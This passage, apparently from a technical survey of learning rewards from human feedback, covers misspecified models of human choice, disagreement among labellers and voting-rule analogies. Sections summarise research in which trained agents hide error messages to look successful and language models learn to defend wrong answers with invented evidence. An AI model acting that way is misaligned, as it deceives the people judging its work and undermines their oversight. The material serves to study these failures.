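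Let $\theta$ be the unknown numbers that define the reward. The developer assumes that a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$, but the real probability is $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$. Maximum likelihood gives $\tilde\theta$ under the assumed model and would have given $\theta^*$ under the real one.

The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a real human model within any chosen KL divergence of the assumed one, however small, for which $\tilde\theta$ is badly wrong. The theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two possible values of $\theta$. (If $\tilde\theta$ happens to fall in the middle of the range, the construction guarantees only a quarter, which is hardly a comfort.)

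In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The developer sees the person pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But when $\theta$ is near 0, and only then, this person is very strongly drawn to a narrow range of numbers around 1. The range can be so narrow that the developer's model of the person's choices is almost identical to the true one, even though the only observation falls inside that range.

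Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice for two reasons. The construction places the person's quirks exactly where the data happen to lie. It also relies on probability density, since the observed action has the highest density but the person would hardly ever choose an action in so narrow a range.

Their encouraging theorem assumes that both models are strongly log-concave in $\theta$ with some constant $c>0$. In that case

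$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

With unlimited data, the estimate $\tilde\theta$ maximises $L(\theta)$, the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions. Strong log-concavity means that $L$ drops by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ between this peak and $\theta^*$. The KL divergence is the gap between $L(\theta^*)$ and the average log-probability under the real model. No model has a higher average than the real one, so the drop is at most the KL divergence. The squared error is therefore at most $2/c$ times the KL divergence, and halving the guaranteed error in the reward requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

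Log-concavity requires the log-probability of each action to have a single peak as $\theta$ varies, so once an action starts to become less likely, it can't become more likely again as $\theta$ moves further in the same direction. This is often reasonable. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't turn them towards vanilla. But there are simple exceptions. In a small maze that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$, so it is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

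For comparisons with fixed features, $c$ corresponds to the information per comparison, which connects the theorem to coverage. In the earlier dataset, 990 comparisons were about whether a summary includes the poster's question and 10 were about whether it invents a detail. With an average error in the human model of 0.001 nats, the weight on the question could be off by roughly 0.1 and the weight on invention by roughly 1. The true weight on invention was 0.85, so an error of that size could reverse its sign. Reward models that are deep networks don't meet the condition, because the likelihood isn't concave in a network's weights.

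Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated people. In three grid mazes, these people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the assumed model approached the real one. The same happened with data from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. These results are reassuring about ordinary human biases, but each experiment inferred only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also moved the assumed model smoothly towards a policy trained to imitate the players, which a developer can't do without knowing how people deviate.

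Misjudging how noisy people's choices are does little harm, however large the mistake, because it only rescales the learned reward and leaves the best response unchanged. If people are twice as noisy as the developer assumes, a policy trained under a KL penalty changes as if $\beta$ had doubled. Misjudging people's patience is more serious. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 today and 2 tomorrow because they halve the value of anything a day away. A developer who assumes a discount of only 10% will infer that tomorrow's reward is worth 1.1, and an agent trained on that estimate would give up the reward of 2 for something worth 1.5.

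Skalse and Abate work out exactly how far a person's behaviour may depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. In one model people act optimally, in another they choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, and a third, related model keeps behaviour as random as possible. For a departure to be tolerable, one of their standards requires the inferred reward to be equivalent to the true one, and another requires it to be within a given distance of the true one. They expect any model of behaviour to be somewhat wrong in all but very narrow domains, because a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that a developer's mistake about which options were available to a person can be catastrophic.

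### Judging a step by its prospects

When people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people also consider where the clip leads. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while the other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

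Their alternative uses regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total future reward available from state $s$ if the agent acts optimally from then on. If actions have certain results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ from $s_0$ to $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t+V^*(s_k)\Big],$$

and the log-odds of preferring one clip to another equal the second clip's regret minus the first's. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so on the usual model people should split evenly. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the agent that went the wrong way has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. On the regret model, 98% of people would prefer the clip that approaches the goal.

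To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught a delivery game to participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. A van crosses a grid where each square of road costs money, and an episode ends with a gain of 50 at the destination or a loss of 50 if the van hits a sheep. The researchers explained the rewards as dollar amounts, so they knew the true reward. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

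The average log loss of the predictions was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people made. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model describes them especially well. With only around 20 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with partial return, but with 180 or more, both models always did. The comparison somewhat favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected part of the dataset specifically to help it.

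Judging by prospects would also explain why labellers in Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment favoured clips where the car was getting closer to passing another. The usual method worked there even though its model of people was probably wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. If people choose by regret and the developer assumes they choose by partial return, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage of each action. The advantage is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally, minus the return from acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

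An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward still behaves optimally. Its total reward from any state is at most zero, and it reaches zero only by choosing a best action every time. When actions have deterministic results and there is no discounting, the advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi=V^*$. This shaping makes learning easier because the agent gets credit for a good action immediately.

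This protection can fail when the learned advantage is only approximate. Comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every step, so the learned values may all be 0.1 too high. An agent could then earn 0.1 per step forever by walking in circles and never finish a task it should finish. If the values are too low, the agent will hurry to end a task it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested two methods, one that treats the learned advantage as a reward and one that takes the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those the sign of the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

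Chatbot training mostly avoids this problem by accident, because developers usually treat each reply as a complete task and train the policy to maximise the score of one reply at a time. If labellers judge a reply by where it takes the conversation, the score is an advantage, and maximising it one reply at a time is correct. The problem would arise if a developer added up the same scores over a long conversation as if they were rewards.

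### Judging what is visible

People may also choose well given what they can see, while missing some of what the model did. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, add this to the standard model. The agent's behaviour produces a full sequence of events $\vec s$, but the person sees only the observations $O(\vec s)$ and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. The person then follows the usual noisy choice rule, using the return they expect under that belief:

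$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s\,').$$

With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF on these choices recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant instead of the true return $G$. The trained policy therefore maximises how good its behaviour looks.

Their main example is an agent that can hide error messages while installing software. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer untouched is worth 0. If an error message appears, the person knows the installation failed. If nothing appears, they think there is an 80% chance that the agent left the computer alone and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so the expected value is −1. Hiding the message therefore raises the return that RLHF learns from −5 to −1 without fixing the installation, and 98% of labellers would prefer the clip with the hidden error to the one that shows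 it.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes people overestimate its performance. They also define overjustification, in which the agent gives up some true reward to make a good impression, for instance by producing needlessly long logs to prove that it did the work. They prove that any policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but is not truly optimal shows at least one of the two.

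In this example, the labellers' belief that there is a 20% chance of a hidden error might be exactly right for the reference policy. But training changes the policy so that it hides errors every time, and the 20% estimate becomes far too low. Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy would disappear on average if people knew the current policy and reasoned perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic. A developer who knew what people believed could instead include those beliefs in the choice model. This sometimes recovers the true return up to a constant. In other cases, two returns that call for different behaviour produce the same choices, so the developer has to let people see more.

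### Persuasive wrong answers

Even when all the relevant information is on the screen, people may not have the time or skill to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes this worse. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was right.

One task was to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The second task was to write programs. There were too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed its two simplest tests.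 This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
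|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. They had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and failed in places people didn't look. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

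The reward model's errors in predicting people's judgments can't fully explain this. The human evaluators approved of the policy's outputs more often after training, so a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would also have scored the trained policy higher. A developer who measured success by human approval would have concluded that the training worked.

The size of the effect may differ in other settings. The models were small, the time limits were tight, and evaluators were wrong on about four questions in ten even before RLHF. The programming reward was also cruder than a model fitted to human judgments. But the task-specific reward produced the largest rise in accepted wrong answers even though the judges who supplied its data had no time limit, so giving labellers more time doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

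### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't learn both people's preferences and their mistakes from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. An observer who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ completely still has to solve $p(R)=\pi$ for both $p$ and $R$, and for any reward, some planner produces that behaviour.

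Their poker example illustrates the ambiguity by showing that opposite desires can explain the same action. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and believe that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he will win.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment. And if a planner $p$ and reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so does a person with the reward $-R$ who consistently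 does the opposite of what $p$ would recommend. Reversing both takes only a few extra characters of code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of someone's biases would need a much longer program than the absurd ones.

The same problem exists for comparisons. In Xing's formula, which multiplies the reward gap by an attention factor $a$, the true rewards with $a=1$ predict the same choices as the reversed rewards with $a=-1$. Observing people in many environments can reduce the ordinary ambiguity of demonstrations, but it need not remove this ambiguity, because a person who always chose the worst option would do so in every environment.

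The usual reply is that nobody needs to infer preferences without assumptions. RLHF assumes that people tend to choose what is better, which rules out the reversed reward. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair, and hope that a few basic assumptions will let observers infer the rest from enough data. They point out that people often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions.

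*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests resource rationality as a candidate. This theory treats people as making good use of limited time, memory and attention, so that many biases become predictable shortcuts. An observer using it would give more weight to decisions that a person had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted the idea because they thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and would equate human goals with the goals of evolution. The objection about evolution is strongest if the theory has to explain every bias, and weaker if it is only used to judge which of two decisions deserves more trust.

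The theorem of Hong and colleagues supports the practical reply, since under its conditions an approximately correct account of people's mistakes leads to an approximately correct reward. However, we can't tell from choices alone whether an account is approximately correct. Wen and colleagues could find the evaluators' mistakes only because they had an answer key. For the reading questions, that key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit, so it relied on the assumption that careful judgments are better than hurried ones. Such modest assumptions can be very useful if developers also pay for the careful judgments.

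### Preferences and values

Tan and colleagues doubt that people's real preferences would be the right target even if developers could correct for mistakes in people's choices and infer those preferences perfectly. They object to what they call the preferentist approach, which represents human values as preferences and tries to satisfy them.

They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as the need arises. A preference ranks one option above another but omits the reason, which we need to predict how the person would judge something new. Someone might prefer summary C because it is accurate or because it sounds friendly. Those two reasons may favour the same responses in the dataset, but they can favour different ones among the responses of a trained policy. Terms such as "honest" and "helpful" both describe and evaluate, and applying them takes more than spotting a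 feature of the text. For example, judging whether a reply helped requires working out what the person was trying to do.

They also argue that some values have no common scale. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option, yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, adding a small payment to one option should decide the choice, but it may not. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this. It would treat an even split as a tie, and a policy trained on the result would choose confidently after a slight change.

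Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as what a good assistant should do, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, which would presumably include summarising a Reddit post. They object to using one reward for a general assistant that people consult about everything.

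A defender of preference learning could accept much of this criticism and keep the method. Developers can ask labellers which reply a good assistant would give, instead of which one they like, and fit a reward to the answers. The mathematics does not require the true reward to be anyone's personal liking. The assistant also has to respond when values conflict, so its behaviour will favour one side whether or not developers represent the choice with a number.

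The first of these replies works mathematically but is weaker in practice, because a labeller's answer about a good assistant is still only a ranking, without the reasons for it. The second is less decisive, because an assistant can set out both options and leave the choice to the user, and a system that represented the conflict would have a reason to do so. Tan and colleagues discuss ways to represent it, including separate scores for separate values and rankings that leave some options uncompared, but acknowledge that it is still unclear how to build agents with such incomplete preferences at scale.

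## When the people giving comparisons disagree

Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is one true reward, and any disagreement between labellers is noise around it. But people also disagree because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while richer students would rather read about something else.

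Suppose 100 students compare a general answer with one that mentions the grant. Sixty prefer the general answer by 1 unit of benefit, and 40 prefer the grant answer by 10. If every student votes for the answer they prefer, the general answer wins 60 to 40, and its fitted reward is higher by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.4. Yet the grant answer is better on average, by $(40\times10-60\times1)/100=3.4$ units. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the votes would be the same if the 60 preferred their answer by 10 units and the 40 preferred theirs by 1.

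A student's income is an example of hidden context, which Siththaranjan and colleagues define as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The most obvious example is the labeller's identity, but hidden context can also include the instructions the labeller was following or even the day of the week. A reward model that doesn't receive this context has to merge conflicting preferences into one score, so fitting it combines those preferences as a voting rule combines votes.

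### The voting rule inside the fit

The election follows a rule called Borda count. Let $p(y,y')$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. The Borda count of $y$ is its overall win rate, the average of $p(y,y')$ over all the responses $y'$ it could face. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by Borda count, provided that developers compare all pairs equally often and the reward can take any value for each response.

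The proof is short. At the maximum of the likelihood, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}p(y,y').$$

We can add one half to each side, as if $y$ had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $F(\hat r(y))$, where $F(t)=\sum_{y'}\sigma(t-\hat r(y'))$ is the same increasing function for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

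Borda count can rank responses differently from both the average benefit and the majority. The next table uses a case from the same paper in which people always vote for the response they prefer.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Benefit to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
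| Win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

Response 1 has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. Response 2 still gets the highest reward, because it beats response 3 by 90 to 10. The 60% who love response 1 could give it the highest reward by falsely voting for response 3 over response 2. Response 2 would then win only 35% of its comparisons, while response 1 would still win 60%.

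The result also depends on which responses developers compare. If response 3 made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses instead of a third, response 1 would come first. Unlike poor coverage, this problem remains even with unlimited data on every pair. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, looked for it in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the answer options as responses and estimated a reward for each group of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

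### What noise reveals about strength of feeling

Noisy choices contain some information about how much people care. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry model, the 60 with a weak preference choose the general answer only 73% of the time, while the other 40 almost never choose it. The grant answer wins with 56% of the votes. The fitted gap of 0.25 has the right sign but is far below the true average of 3.4.

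This correction is limited. If 70 students had the weak preference and 30 the strong one, the general answer would win at least 51% of the votes however much the 30 cared. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example and shows that, when differences between responses follow a normal distribution, standard fitting recovers a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, so people who are sure of what they want count least.

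The fit gives the right order in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks responses by average benefit if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Aouad and colleagues assume only that these departures are symmetric, which means the majority in each pair favours the response with the higher average. Their method therefore looks for the reward whose ranking agrees with as many votes as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps in reward. With simulated people modelled on real ones, this method cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulation did not impose symmetry. The students are a clear exception, because a few gain a lot and many lose a little.

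### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version the model outputs an average $\mu(y)$ and a spread $s(y)$, and predicts that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

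where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version it assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context and, unlike a standard error, would not vanish with unlimited data.

They tested the method on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Mixing the two sets hides which criterion each label reflects. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the data, then used it to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

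| Reward model | Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, using the lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten rewards | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

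The learned distributions helped only when the researchers scored each response by its 1st percentile, the reward it would exceed 99% of the time. A harmful but useful response has a high average reward but a wide spread, so its 1st percentile is low. The method also detected the conflict without information about which labels were for helpfulness and which were for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness labels alone and 77% for harmlessness labels alone, but 53% for the mixture.

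To get this result, the researchers had to make the conflict harder to detect. In the original data, most harmlessness labels came with obviously harmful prompts, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite standard. They scored existing responses and did not train a policy.

A cautious rule suits this case because the hidden objection is about harm. But the same rule could drop the grant answer, which 60 of the 100 students mildly dislike, and that would hurt the students who need it most.

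The learned spread also depends on the formula's assumption that the rewards of the two responses are independent. But one person judges both, and someone who likes the first may tend to like the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model with normally distributed rewards, pairwise choices can't identify these correlations, but asking people to pick the best of three responses can.

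### How reward learning differs from an election

Social choice theory, the study of voting rules, has ready-made tests for judging those rules. But Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that the tests need adjusting for RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks them all. In RLHF the possible prompts and responses are endless, each labeller sees only a few, and nobody controls which labellers judge which responses. The labellers, such as InstructGPT's small group of contractors, may also not represent the users.

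An election picks a winner from a list of candidates, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody judged, and training may then make some of those responses common. Dai and Fleisig distinguish two problems, generalising from judged responses to new ones and combining the judgements of people who disagree, and say that RLHF research had concentrated almost entirely on the first.

They rewrite some of the standard tests accordingly, including unanimity. In an election, unanimity means that if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the voting rule must rank the preferred candidate higher. Their version covers people and responses outside the dataset. If everyone in the population would prefer one response to another by more than some margin $\varepsilon$, the learned reward should score it higher by more than $\varepsilon$.

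### Failing a unanimous vote

Standard reward fitting can fail even the ordinary version of this test. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and assumes that every labeller's preferences take the same form. It proves that Bradley–Terry fitting, along with a wide class of similar methods, can rank a response above one that every labeller prefers. Borda count never does this when each labeller ranks the responses consistently. The failure arises because a few shared weights have to fit all the responses.

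Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain it with a single labeller who values accuracy ten times as much as length. Compared with a plain response, a long one has one extra unit of length, and a careful one is 0.01 units more accurate and 0.01 units shorter. She ranks the long response first, the careful one second and the plain one last. If the overall size of the weights is capped, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on length, because two of her three comparisons involve a big difference in length. This places the careful response below the plain one.

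Disagreement between labellers limits the weights, as the cap does. If one labeller prefers the long response and another the plain one, a large gap between the two responses' scores would predict one labeller's choice very badly, so the fit keeps the weights small. Frequent comparisons and large differences then dominate the fit.

More flexible rewards do not automatically solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width. These are existence proofs, so they do not establish how often large reward models fail. For weighted sums of features, they restore unanimity in an idealised dataset whose comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal lengths. Large groups of labellers are rarely unanimous. The result is more worrying when the "voters" are a few written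 principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a response that is worse on every principle can still get the higher reward.

Ge and colleagues also require the reward to reproduce the ranking given by majority votes on every pair, if that ranking is consistent. The three-response table breaks this requirement, since majorities rank response 1 first, 2 second and 3 last. Ge and colleagues construct a rule based on how many majority contests each response wins. It satisfies both requirements, but it replaces the usual loss function and takes full rankings as input.

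*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. When there are three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking must sometimes override a unanimous preference, sometimes let an irrelevant option affect the order of two others, or give one person all the power. Under Borda count, an irrelevant option can affect the order of others, as response 3 did. Dai and Fleisig argue that these limits don't make public input hopeless, because which properties are worth having depends on the decision.

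### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the outcome can be for people on average. They scale each person's benefit from 0 to 1 and assume that each person's comparisons follow their own Bradley–Terry model, with log-odds equal to $\kappa$ times the difference in benefit. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the trained policy's average benefit, in the worst possible population, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

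With one comparison per person and many possible responses, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 at $\kappa=1$ and 2.5 at $\kappa=5$. To see why, take $\kappa=5$ and suppose that 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The remaining 80% get nothing from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits the vote almost exactly evenly, so the data give no clue as to which response is special. Its average benefit is 0.2 and that of every other response is 0.08.

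Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than this minimum. Its distortion at $\kappa=5$ could be as high as 6.4 without a KL limit, and with one the worst case grows exponentially in $\kappa$. The example that shows this growth has three responses, one of which is popular and appears in most of the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. The fitted reward describes the popular response well and the other two badly, and the KL limit forces the policy to choose between those two. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

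An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without a KL limit. It estimates how often people prefer each response to every other response, then finds the policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average. It can also randomise when there is no clear winner. In an experiment from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), the group's preferences among colours formed a cycle, and a policy trained with RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour every time.

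These bounds all describe worst cases, and they assume that a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. Comparisons can't confirm that assumption, because a student who needs the grant can make the same choices as one who reads carefully and likes the grant answer slightly better.

### Whose reward to learn

A developer can optimise for an average reward, the reward of a particular group, a separate reward for each user, or a compromise designed to limit the damage. The data collected at the start restrict which of these the developer can choose later.

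| Target | Result for the 100 students | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Everyone gets the grant answer | Scores, or comparisons linked to the people who made them |
| Group reward | Each income group gets the answer it prefers | Comparisons with known group membership, in training and in use |
| Personalised reward | Each student gets the answer they prefer | Several comparisons from each user, or details that predict their preferences |
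| Robust aggregate, such as Nash learning | Everyone gets the general answer if votes are noiseless | Anonymous comparisons covering the relevant pairs |

Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising people's average reward when one policy has to serve everyone. Comparisons leave the zero point of each person's reward unknown, but this doesn't affect how the average ranks responses. The zero point can matter for a rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person, because changing it can change who is worst off.

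Fitting a model to people's scores would recover the average directly, but people give less consistent scores than comparisons. With comparisons, even two labels from the same person help, because they allow an estimate of how much people's reward gaps vary and hence a partial correction. A full solution is possible if $m$ equally common types of people each label every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the amount by which type $u$ prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$. Then

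$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y_2)}{P(\text{all prefer } y_1)}=\prod_{u}e^{\Delta_u}=e^{m\bar\Delta},$$

so the log-odds among unanimous verdicts are $m$ times the average gap $\bar\Delta$. Shirali and colleagues tried this with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for standard fitting. However, they had to keep drawing labels until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Fitting a separate reward to each type and averaging the results uses the labels more efficiently.

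If developers know which groups users belong to, they can give different groups different answers. But users often belong to several groups, and treating every combination separately would leave little data for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes all of a user's groups into account, using a single comparison per person. With unlimited data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. The number of people needed in the dataset grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so it is ten times larger when that group has 1% of users than when it has 10%. In a test with real ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with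 1.28 for Nash learning. The benefit is greatest when members of a group share a favourite, so grouping students by income should help far more than grouping them by eye colour.

Developers who didn't record who made each comparison need strong extra assumptions to discover the types of labeller from the votes. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), developers can't use anonymous either-or labels to distinguish lasting differences between people from forced choices by people who had no preference. Letting labellers abstain helps, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes a similar case for a third option.

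Even a perfectly personalised reward is wrong for some questions. Shirali and colleagues would keep a single policy where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Dai and Fleisig similarly distinguish preferences that a model can adapt to each user from judgments that affect everyone. For example, the best way to explain a maths problem can vary by student, but how a chatbot discusses a conspiracy theory also affects people who never use it.

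## How optimisation turns a wrong reward into wrong behaviour

Any learned reward will contain errors. A reward model that ranks most pairs of responses correctly can still produce a bad policy, because training moves the policy towards responses with high scores, and some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

### Three sources of lost reward

Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true reward of responses from a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ for their average learned reward. Let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the policy with the highest average true reward, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting the two learned averages splits the shortfall into three parts:

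$$J(\pi_{\text{best}})-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{best}})-\hat J(\pi_{\text{best}})}_{\text{best policy underrated}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi_{\text{best}})-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{incomplete optimisation}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}.$$

The middle part is positive if the optimiser fails to find responses that score as well as the best policy's, or if a KL penalty keeps the policy from producing them. If training maximises the learned reward perfectly, this part is zero or negative, and the whole shortfall comes from errors in the learned reward.

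*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves a version of this for multi-step tasks where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. It calls the error on the best policy "intrinsic uncertainty" and shows that no method can eliminate it. It calls the error on the trained policy "spurious correlation" because the policy and the errors come from the same data.

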